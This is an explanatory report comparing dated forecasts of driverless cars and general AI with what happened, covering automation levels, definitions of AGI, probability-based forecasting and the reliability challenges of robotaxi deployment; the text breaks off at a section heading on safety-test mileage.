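# Forecasts of driverless cars and general AI, and how research direction changes them

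## What these forecasts predict and how they are stated

A driverless car carries people through ordinary traffic without a human driving. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. For decades, engineers, company heads and academics have predicted when both will arrive. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated capability will arrive, whether it comes from a chief executive's remark on stage or a survey of thousands of scientists.

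Timelines are hard to compare with each other or with what actually happened unless the reader knows what each forecaster meant by "arrival" and how confident they were. The years alone don't show how much two forecasters disagree, since they may name the same year for quite different things, or name years far apart while agreeing about nearly everything.

### Levels of driving automation

Engineers sort driving systems into the six levels defined in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. The levels depend on who does the driving (steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to it) and on who takes over when something goes wrong.

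- Level 0: the human does all of it, though the car may sound a warning or brake in an emergency.
- Level 1: the system either steers or controls speed, and the human does the rest.
- Level 2: the system steers and controls speed, but the human must watch the road and step in.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving in some conditions, such as slow freeway traffic. The human need not watch, but must take over on request.
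- Level 4: nobody has to take over. If the system fails, or comes to the edge of the conditions it can handle, it brings the car to a safe stop by itself.
- Level 5: the same as Level 4, but on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage. A Level 5 car may still pull over and wait out a flood or a white-out.

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Level 4 is driverless travel within limits, and Level 5 is driverless travel anywhere.

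"Level 4" means very little without an operating domain, which is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather for which a company designs its system (SAE's own term is "operational design domain"). As SAE points out, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. A prediction made in 2015 that "Level 4 vehicles" would exist by 2020 would therefore already have been true. The levels classify systems by the role the designer gave the human, not by how well they drive, so a Level 4 car that crashes every week is still Level 4.

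Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which are cars that carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Its service in Los Angeles is a practical example of an operating domain. In November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) that Waymo had added three South Bay communities to a service area of about 210 square miles, but that riders still could not travel to or from the city's main airport. Waymo was discussing access with airport officials, so this limit has to do with permission and may have nothing to do with software.

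The domain in which driverless cars operate can also shrink. The same month, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after two incidents, including one in which three cars drove into a construction zone. Waymo then suspended paid freeway trips in every market that had them, including those in Arizona, Florida and Texas, as the Bulgarian newspaper Sega reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). A forecast of "robotaxis on freeways by 2026" would have looked correct at the start of November and doubtful two or three weeks later.

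### Four events that people call arrival

Even with the level and the domain fixed, "driverless cars will arrive by 2030" can refer to at least four events. One is a demonstration in which a car completes a drive, usually on a route its engineers chose. Another is the launch of the first driverless robotaxi service that members of the public can pay to ride. A third is service in many cities, and a fourth is the point when most car trips are driverless.

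These events have different causes, so a date for one is a poor guide to the date of the next. A demonstration needs the system to work once, while a service needs it to work thousands of times a day with nobody in the car to catch a mistake. Service in many cities also depends on permits, maps, depots and money. For most trips to be driverless, the cars must also be cheap and plentiful, and people must give up their own cars. Waymo has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and now operates in 15 US cities. A first service and service in many cities have therefore both happened, whether earlier or later than forecast, but humans still drive on most trips.

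Forecasts of general AI have the same ambiguity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, distinguishes between when a capable system first exists, when it spreads into widely used products and workplaces, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. If we add a demonstration as an earlier stage, these correspond fairly well to the events in driving.

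| Event | Driving | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A car completes a chosen route | A system does well on a chosen set of tests |
| First real instance | Paying passengers ride with no driver in one area | A system with the full capability exists, probably inside the company that built it |
| Wide use | Robotaxis run in many cities | Many products and workplaces depend on the system |
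| Transformation | Most trips are driverless | Productivity and employment change measurably |

Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast when its effects will appear. Sarma and colleagues observe that an AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. It is unclear how long the gap between capability and effects will be. Factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across whole sectors, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

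Forecasts of the first real driverless car are much easier to check than forecasts of the first real AGI. Anyone in San Francisco can see whether a car has a driver, but a company may have the first system that qualifies as AGI for some time before outsiders can test it, and even its developers may find it hard to establish what it can do.

### AGI, HLMI and the automated coder

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and the AI researcher Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). The term has never had an agreed definition. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that this is not general at all, because it leaves out physical tasks such as walking.

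In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) deliberately left out physical skill and tried to make the rest of the definition measurable. They took a well-educated adult as the standard, divided cognition into ten abilities such as reasoning, vision and memory, and gave each a tenth of the score. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories.

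Surveys of researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defined HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption". This is a very high bar because it includes physical tasks and requires the machines to be cheaper as well as better, though it is easier to meet in that nobody has to have bought the machines.

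Small changes in wording matter. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the median date was 69 years later. Müller and Bostrom also used the term HLMI in an older survey, but they defined it as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much easier standard to meet.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses a narrower milestone called the automated coder. This is AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group has mostly replaced the term AGI with milestones like this one. It tracks coding because AI that writes all of a laboratory's software would speed up research toward more general systems.

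| Term | Tasks covered | Standard | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Nearly all cognitive tasks | Human performance | No |
| HLMI | Every task, physical ones included | Better than human workers, without help | Yes: the machines must be cheaper |
| Automated coder | Coding at a leading AI company | Worth more to the company than its human programmers | Indirectly, through the company's choice |

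Suppose a system is an automated coder, meaning that it writes, tests and repairs software so well that a leading laboratory would rather lose its programmers than lose the system. If neither it nor any other machine can rewire a house as well and as cheaply as an electrician, HLMI has not arrived, because one such job is enough to rule it out. If the system forgets within days what it was taught, it also fails the memory part of the AGI test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, however good its code. Had three forecasters each predicted a different one of these milestones for that year, the automated coder forecast would be right and the other two would be wrong.

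Whether a real system counts as AGI also depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to test the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions that score task performance. It failed under three other families, and it could not be settled under the economic definitions because there was too little evidence that AI had replaced workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and it would have to be repeated for newer models. Still, better models will not end the disagreement until one of them satisfies all five families.

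Forecasting sites have to choose a test for AGI, and the choice affects the predicted date. The best-known AGI question on Metaculus, a site that pools many forecasters' predictions, includes robotic skills but not the ability to carry out long projects. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, criticizes the question as both too strict and too loose. Weak robotics could delay a "yes" answer until long after AI can do remote office work, but a system could also pass while being unable to do most remote jobs.

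### Forecasts as probabilities over years

A forecast that gives only a single year doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A fuller forecast gives the probability *F*(*t*) that the event will have happened by each year *t*. *F* never falls over time, and it need not reach 100%, because the event may never happen. The median date is the year in which *F* reaches 50%.

Few people can draw such a curve directly, so survey teams build one from a few points. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) stresses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment.

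Consider an invented forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2070. A headline would shorten this to "AGI by 2040", leaving out the 10% chance that it arrives in the next few years, which is enough for a government to worry about, and the 20% chance that it arrives after 2070 or never. Her forecast has no average date, because "never" has no year. Another forecaster might give 10% by 2037, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2043. Both have a median of 2040, but if AGI arrived in 2055, he would have been badly wrong, while she had left about a 35% chance that it would come even later or never.

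The median can also move when the forecaster hasn't changed her mind. Suppose 2030 ends without AGI and our forecaster has learned nothing else. She must drop the 10% she had placed on arrival by then and scale up the remaining 90% to total 100%. Her chance of arrival by 2040 is now (50 − 10) / 90, or about 44%. If she spreads her probability evenly between 2040 and 2070, her median moves to 2045. If 2040 also passes without AGI, it moves to 2065. Someone who heard only her medians would think she kept postponing the date, even though she had kept the same forecast throughout. A slipping date is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting until one has seen her full probability curve. Hardly any single outcome can refute a wide curve, so judging a forecaster fairly requires many forecasts.

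Real forecasts are often this lopsided. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, a forecaster on the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. His median was five years after his 10% date and more than fifty years before his 90% date. He has since updated the forecast.

Many forecasts are also conditional. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project made explicit that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. If a law stopped the largest training runs and a forecast date then passed, the forecast would not have failed, because its condition would not have been met.

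### The claim about research direction

A research direction is the family of methods to which a field devotes most of its people, money and computing. Many researchers think the arrival date of driverless cars or AGI depends on which methods the field pursues, as well as on how much effort and computing it puts in. If they are right, choosing different methods could move that date years earlier or later, even with the same resources.

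## Forecasts of driverless cars compared with what happened

Forecasts of driverless cars are easier to check than forecasts of general AI, because many of the predicted dates have passed. Most of the famous dates came from companies, and most were too early. Forecasters with less commercial interest were generally more accurate, though at least one was years too cautious.

### Demonstrations before the forecasts

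In 1994 two cars drove themselves for more than 625 miles on three-lane highways around Paris, at up to 80 miles per hour. They used cameras and onboard computers to change lanes and overtake. Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, led the team that developed their vision system as part of PROMETHEUS, a European research program. The next year a car from Carnegie Mellon University traveled from Pittsburgh to San Diego, hands-free for more than 98% of the way, according to a history of the field by the news site Quartz.

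DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, then organized races. In 2004, 15 teams attempted a 142-mile course through the desert between California and Nevada. None finished, and the best car, again from Carnegie Mellon, covered 7.5 miles. In 2005, five of 23 finalists completed a second desert course, and Stanford University won. In 2007, DARPA used an urban course with traffic, intersections and street signs, and six cars finished.

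In a year and a half, the longest drive in the desert races went from 7.5 miles to the whole course, and two years later cars were racing in traffic. Google hired leading engineers from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and launched its own car project in 2009. People understandably expected a product within a decade, although the races and the drives of the 1990s were all demonstrations. The races ran on courses closed to the public, and the 1990s cars had an engineer aboard to take over.

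### What companies promised

Chris Urmson was technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team that won the DARPA Urban Challenge in 2007, and by 2015 he was running Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In a TED talk that year, he said his elder son would be old enough for a driver's license in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy wouldn't need one. That implies a date of about late 2019. This was more a hope than a forecast, but people have quoted it as a forecast ever since.

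Carmakers were more specific, and Quartz lists several of their dates. Mark Fields, then head of Ford, said in 2015 that by 2021 Ford would have a Level 4 car with no pedals or steering wheel, for use in a predefined area. Volvo also promised a self-driving model for 2021. Carlos Ghosn of Renault-Nissan expected an autonomous car for city streets in 2020 and, "probably", a driverless one in 2025. John Zimmer, who co-founded the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars by 2021. The bank Morgan Stanley had made even bolder forecasts in 2013 and 2014, predicting complete autonomous capability as early as 2018 and full market penetration by 2026.

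Some people in the industry were more cautious. In 2014 Travis Kalanick, then head of Uber, told his drivers that the change would take decades and mentioned 2035. Gill Pratt of the Toyota Research Institute said in 2017 that nobody was close to Level 5. By 2019 the more optimistic companies were lowering their expectations. Jim Hackett, the new head of Ford, admitted that the company had expected the cars too soon, and Lyft postponed its target for making most of its rides autonomous to 2029.

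Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, reviewed 21 dated predictions about driverless cars that were on public record in March 2017 (*Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, 2021). Twelve had come due by the start of 2021, and none had come true.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, kept giving new dates for full autonomy. In 2015 Tesla promised it within three years. In 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from New York to Los Angeles by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he announced a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but at the end of 2020 Brooks counted none. During 2020 Musk predicted Level 5 for that year, and then in December he predicted full autonomy for 2021. Tesla launched a robotaxi service in 2025, and Musk promised that it would reach half the US population by the end of the year. According to Origo's *Mutatjuk, miért veszélyesek az önvezető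 autók!* (2026), at the end of 2025 the service operated only in Austin and, with human drivers, around San Francisco.

The most recent target on this list came closer to being met. Teslarati's *Tesla confirms Robotaxi expansion plans with new cities and aggressive timeline* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Tesla planned to open its Robotaxi service in seven more cities by the middle of the year. By early September the service was running in five of them, but not in Phoenix or Las Vegas.

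### Forecasts from people with less to sell

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published his own dated predictions and promised to score them every New Year for 32 years. He wrote most of them as "no earlier than" dates. He predicted a driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pickup points and limits on weather and time of day, no earlier than 2022. Such services would reach ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. A service that picked people up and dropped them off anywhere, even just within a limited area, would come no earlier than 2032.

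At a London event in 2013, someone asked Brad Templeton, who had advised Google's car project, when robotaxis would arrive in the city. He jokingly answered June 22, 2026. In *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026), he explains that he based the joke on his real estimates at the time. He judges it almost exactly right, because three companies were by then waiting for regulatory approval to start.

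Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, describe a tournament in which nearly 1,600 people gave probabilities for 17 questions about cars between July 2017 and August 2018. One question was whether Waymo would launch a driverless service open to the public before July 1, 2018. The crowd's forecast began at about 75% in November 2017, fell over the winter and had settled at 15% when the organizers closed the question with a "yes" on March 13. They counted Waymo's Early Rider Program, a trial for selected passengers, and allowed a safety operator anywhere in the car except the driver's seat. The crowd also initially gave a 70% probability to a General Motors test in New York City by April 2018, but no test took place.

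Early in 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made similar bets about a dozen times because everyone disagreed with him. His own probability was 60% that April, between 50% and 60% by mid-2017, and below 50% in 2018. He lost because only Phoenix clearly qualified by July 2023. He later thought that 30% to 40% would have been a better estimate in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as his 60%. He also made a new forecast for ten of the fifty largest US cities, with a median of two and a half years, or about January 2026.

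### What happened

Waymo began charging for rides around Phoenix in 2018, with safety drivers in the cars. In 2019 it removed the drivers from some cars in Chandler, a suburb, for a small group of approved riders, and in October 2020 it opened the driverless service there to the public. Brooks still refused to count it. Waymo had remote overseers and would not say whether each one watched more than one car, so he could not rule out that every taxi still had its own human overseer.

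General Motors' subsidiary Cruise started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, at night and in part of the city. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding robotaxis.

Waymo kept growing, from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, when it operated in ten cities, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo: Καταγράφει ραγδαία αύξηση του αριθμού των επιβατών στις ΗΠΑ* (2026). Its weekly rides doubled roughly every six or seven months. Weeks earlier, it had operated in six metropolitan areas, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), so it expanded to ten cities in February or March 2026.

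Growth has slowed since. In October, CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* (2026) still put the total at more than 500,000 rides a week. The best recent numbers come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record, about 50% higher than a year earlier, but a weak July and August left the quarter's total 3% below the previous quarter's. Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove in the state.

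Estimating Waymo's national ride total takes some guesswork. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, lists at least 3,800 Waymo cars, which fits the nearly 3,900 that CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) says Waymo recalled in June. But Herger's guess of 4 million rides a month looks too high, because he scaled it up from 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, while the regulator's data showed about 1.25 million a month in all of California that summer. A little over half of the cars on his list are in California. If the rest are as busy, Waymo gives somewhere around 630,000 rides a week.

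Counts of the cities Waymo serves differ. When it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, Compton (2026) counted 14 cities in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, while Herger counted 15 because San José is a separate city. In November, the company's figure was 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. As far as outsiders can tell, Waymo is not yet profitable. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter.

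Tesla started much later than Waymo and has grown quickly. It began service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and removed the monitor from a few public rides in January 2026. That spring it had at most eight cars without monitors, and perhaps only four, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* (2026). By September Tesla had driven a million miles without monitors, in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Waymo had driven more than 200 million, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). In mid-November Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on Texas's register of automated vehicles and Waymo had 1,321, though a registered car may not be carrying passengers, as Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes. On December 2 Tesla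 extended its Austin service area to 690 square miles, more than four times the size of Waymo's there, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026).

Amazon's Zoox, whose cars have no steering wheel or pedals, opened free public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025. As of March 2026, it planned to charge for rides but had not started.

Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, is probably the biggest operator outside the United States. It gave 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the number a year earlier, according to Baidu's announcement that it had begun testing in London (Baidu, 2026). It averaged about 246,000 rides a week, half of Waymo's rate at the time. By October, Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities, some of them only for testing. Its cars covered about 34 million kilometers in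 the third quarter, according to the company's results (Baidu, 2026), compared with about 54 million for Waymo's cars in California alone. Pony.ai and WeRide also run paid services, but not in the United States.

Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first self-driving taxis in September 2026. The Associated Press's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) includes a photograph of a driver with his hands ready to intervene, and Wayve (2026) calls the rides "supervised".

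### The forecasts scored

In this table, "early" means the event came before the forecast date, and a plus sign means the event has still not happened, so the error is growing.

| Forecaster | Exact event | Date given | What happened | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, 2013–14 | Complete autonomous capability | 2018 | Driverless service near Phoenix in October 2020; no Level 5 car | 2 late, or 8+ |
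| Templeton, 2013 | Robotaxis in London | June 22, 2026 | Rides with a safety driver in September 2026; none without by late November | 0.2 late, or 0.4+ |
| Urmson, 2015 | His son needs no license | Late 2019 | Robotaxis in parts of some cities | 7+ in most of the US |
| Tesla, 2015 | Full autonomy | 2018 | Tesla rides without a monitor in Austin in January 2026 | 7 late, in one city |
| Ford, 2015 | Its own Level 4 car without pedals or wheel | 2021 | None from Ford; Zoox opened rides in such a car in September 2025 | 5+, or 4 late for any maker |
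| Zimmer, 2016 | Most Lyft rides self-driving | 2021 | Around 1% of US ride-hailing trips in 2026 | 5+ |
| Ghosn, 2016 | A driverless car | 2025 | Robotaxis in 2020; no driverless Renault or Nissan on sale | 5 early, or 1+ |
| Christiano, 2016 | Ride-hailing in ten US cities | July 2023, at even odds | Waymo in ten cities by March 2026 | 2.6 late |
| Brooks, 2018 | Restricted taxi service in a major US city | Not before 2022 | Cruise in San Francisco, June 2022 | None |
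| Brooks, 2018 | Such services in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Waymo, by March 2026 | None |
| Brooks, 2018 | Pickup and drop-off anywhere in an area | Not before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, by 2024 | At least 7 early |
| Musk, 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | 1,507 on the Texas register in November 2026 | 6+ |
| Musk, 2025 | Tesla service for half the US population | End of 2025 | Six metropolitan areas without monitors by September 2026 | Nearly 1+ |

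Several rows have two answers, nearly always because "arrival" can mean different things. Suppose somebody in 2015 had predicted "driverless cars by 2020". If a demonstration counts, they arrived 26 years early, on the highways around Paris. If arrival means the first service that let ordinary people hail a car with no driver in it, they arrived on time, in October 2020. If it means service in ten cities, they arrived in 2026, more than five years late. If it means that most trips are driverless, nobody can yet say how wrong the forecast was.

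This helps Ghosn, who said only "driverless car". It helps the other promises much less, because most of them were specific. Ford specified a car without pedals, Zimmer a majority of rides and Musk a million vehicles. None of those came true on time under any reasonable interpretation.

The tournament question about Waymo shows the same effect on a probability. A common scoring method squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The crowd's final 15% scored 0.72, far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by saying 50% to everything. The forecasters were arguably right about what Waymo would do but wrong about what the question's rules would count. If the organizers had required a service that any member of the public could use, the answer would have been "no" until October 2020, and the same 15% would have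 scored 0.02.

Brooks's 2032 prediction is the clearest example of a forecast that was too cautious, though he could dispute that. A Waymo rider in San Francisco can choose almost any address, but the car picks the exact spot at the curb, and Brooks wanted a taxi that would go three meters further if the passenger asked. His other objection, about human oversight, has weakened. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, about 4 times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. The cars still get human help, but that rate suggests they don't each have a full-time overseer.

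Templeton's forecast is a near miss in either version, and its score will worsen the longer London waits for a taxi with no one in the driver's seat. Waymo aimed to launch there in 2026, but by November the expected date for public rides had slipped to 2027, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*.

### Promoters and calibrated forecasters

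A forecaster is calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. One forecast can't establish this, so neither Templeton's success nor Christiano's lost bet shows much about how well calibrated either man is. An even chance of reaching ten cities by mid-2023 is compatible with reaching them in early 2026. Christiano's second forecast did very well, as Waymo had ten cities within about two months of his new median. One of them, Orlando, is too small to be among the fifty largest cities, but San José can replace it in the count if counted separately.

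Musk's record is different because he made so many forecasts. One missed date would prove little, but all his dates after the first were less than two years away when he gave them, and the events kept failing to happen. If the dates had been honest median estimates, about half should have been met. They look more like targets or advertising, and Brooks points out that they helped Tesla's share price. Like Musk, the carmakers gave no probabilities and had investors to impress.

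Brooks was not selling a driverless car, and he deserves credit for scoring his predictions publicly, but their form makes his record look better than it is. "No earlier than 2025" is correct whether the event comes in 2026 or 2080, and only an earlier arrival can prove it wrong. A pessimist who makes predictions in this form will often be right without showing that he knows when anything will happen.

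The promoters' dates did not represent the opinion of the field. Christiano recalled that most experts and technology people he spoke to thought even odds of driverless cars in ten cities by 2023 were too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He found the wild optimism mainly in company valuations, vague headlines and Musk's statements. He was relying on memory, and he probably remembered mainly the people who would bet against him. But his account fits Pratt's remarks in 2017, and the experts turned out to be right. The tournament crowd was less cautious, and Kapoor and colleagues found that its forecasts started out optimistic on six of eight questions about autonomous vehicles and usually became less optimistic as the deadline approached.

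### Forecasts still open

Some old forecasts are for dates that are still years away. Brooks's earliest date for service in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities is 2028. Lyft's revised target for making most of its rides autonomous falls in 2029. Henrik Christensen, a roboticist at the University of California San Diego, predicted in 2017 that children born that year would never get to drive a car, which can be tested in about 2033. The engineering association IEEE expected three in four vehicles to be fully autonomous by 2040.

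Waymo planned to expand to more than 20 additional cities during 2026, according to Infobae, but as of December it had added eight or nine. It aims to expand to Madrid and Tokyo in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. Dubai's goal is for a quarter of all trips in the city to be autonomous by 2030, which Baidu and Uber cited when they announced their service there.

The most useful open forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs with over 330 computer scientists, economists and other specialists. FRI asked them what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in vehicles of Level 4 or above. The share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024, and the experts' median forecast was 7.3% for 2027 and 20% for 2030.

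FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes the reasoning of Dan Mayland, a forecaster with a strong record in earlier tournaments. Mayland assumed that the share would double every year, from 0.27% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. His 2030 figure is close to the experts', but their forecast implies that the share triples every year until 2027 and then grows by only about 40% a year. Mayland thought the experts had underestimated how long it would take to build the cars and satisfy one regulator after another.

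So far the doubling looks closer. Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024. If it now gives 500,000 to 630,000, and the total number of ride-hailing trips hasn't changed much, its share is around 1%, about what two doublings from 0.27% would give. Robotaxis' share would have to grow about sevenfold in roughly a year to reach 7.3% in 2027. Reaching the 2030 target would take only a little more than a doubling each year, but Waymo's rides in California grew by 50% in the year to September. At that rate the national share would be between 5% and 6% at the end of 2030, unless new cities and Tesla's growing fleet make up the difference.

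## Why reliable driving took longer than demonstrations suggested

In 2007 six cars finished DARPA's urban course in traffic, but the public could not hail a car with no driver in it until 2020. Much of the delay came from the difference between a car that usually drives well and one that a company can leave unsupervised. Suppose one car makes an average of one serious error, meaning one that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in, every 1,000 miles, and another makes one every million miles. The first will finish a 20-mile demonstration without a serious error 98% of the time and the second 99.998% of the time, so a passenger could take several rides in each without noticing a difference. But a fleet that drives a million miles a week would have about a thousand serious errors a week with the first car and about one with the second.

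### The march of nines

In about 2014, Andrej Karpathy had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car and thought the technology was very close. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, recalled the ride in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He now describes what followed as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Each extra nine cuts failures tenfold, and Karpathy thinks each takes about the same amount of work.

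If he is right, the time needed grows with the logarithm of the reliability required. If each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes *y* years, reducing the rate from *a* to *b* takes *y* × log₁₀(*a*/*b*) years. Going from one serious failure per 1,000 miles to one per 1,000,000 requires three tenfold cuts, which would take six years at two years each. Two years is a reasonable figure for Tesla, because Karpathy thinks his team got through two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months.

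| Miles per serious failure | Failures per million miles | Years at 2 years per cut | Years at 15 months per cut | Years if only the first two cuts speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6 | 3.75 | 4.5 |

After two years at the original pace, the engineers have removed 900 of the 999 failures they need to remove. The car looks 90% finished, but two thirds of the work remains. An honest engineer who judged progress by how often the car failed could easily have promised a product years too early.

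A new method that shortens each cut to 15 months brings the total to under four years. But a method can help with common problems and not with rare ones. If it speeds up only the first two cuts, the total is four and a half years, and the saving falls from two years and three months to a year and a half. If the new method makes the last cut take more than three and a half years, the company would have finished sooner with the old one, even though the new one made the first two cuts faster.

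Small errors in the target matter little in this model, because doubling the required reliability adds only about seven months to the forecast. Overestimating the present car's reliability by a factor of 100, which is easy to do after a good demonstration, makes the forecast four years too early. Real systems can fall this far short of human drivers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

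Karpathy's rule is an impression from one career, and he wasn't sure how many nines Tesla had covered. Later cuts in the failure rate are probably harder, because engineers need failures to learn from. Collecting 100 of them takes 100,000 miles when the car fails every 1,000 miles, but 100 million miles when it fails every million. For each cut to take the same time, the company has to drive about ten times as far as during the last one, or make up the difference in simulation. Waymo's mileage did grow that quickly. Its driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in 2020 and about 39 million in 2024, according to company figures that Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) cite in *Rise of the machines*.

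Patel suggested a different explanation to Karpathy, that much of the decade went into building basic perception and common sense, which today's general AI models already have. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because those models still make many mistakes. If Patel is right, the early reductions in the failure rate were slow for a reason that no longer applies, but the last ones may still be slow.

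### Rare road events

The last nines of reliability depend mostly on handling events that hardly any driver ever sees. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles and will probably never meet an event that happens once in 10 million miles, but a large fleet meets it routinely. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 171 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. The increase works out to between 3.5 and 4 million miles a week, so the fleet meets a one-in-10-million-mile event about every three weeks.

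In December 2025 a major power failure knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic. Cars that share software can all make the same mistake at once, whereas human drivers make mistakes at different times and places. A fleet therefore needs to handle a citywide event more reliably than any individual driver does.

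Waymo's cars deal with many odd situations by asking a person. In California last summer, remote staff helped them about once every 200 miles. Waymo's cars have been in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, so the requests for help were roughly 7,500 times as frequent. A car can get through a scene it doesn't understand if it recognizes that something is strange, stops safely and gets a correct answer. Remote assistance let Waymo launch long before its cars could manage entirely alone, which probably shortened the wait for driverless service. It fails when stopping is dangerous, as in the power failure, or when the human gives the wrong answer.

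### How many miles a safety test needs

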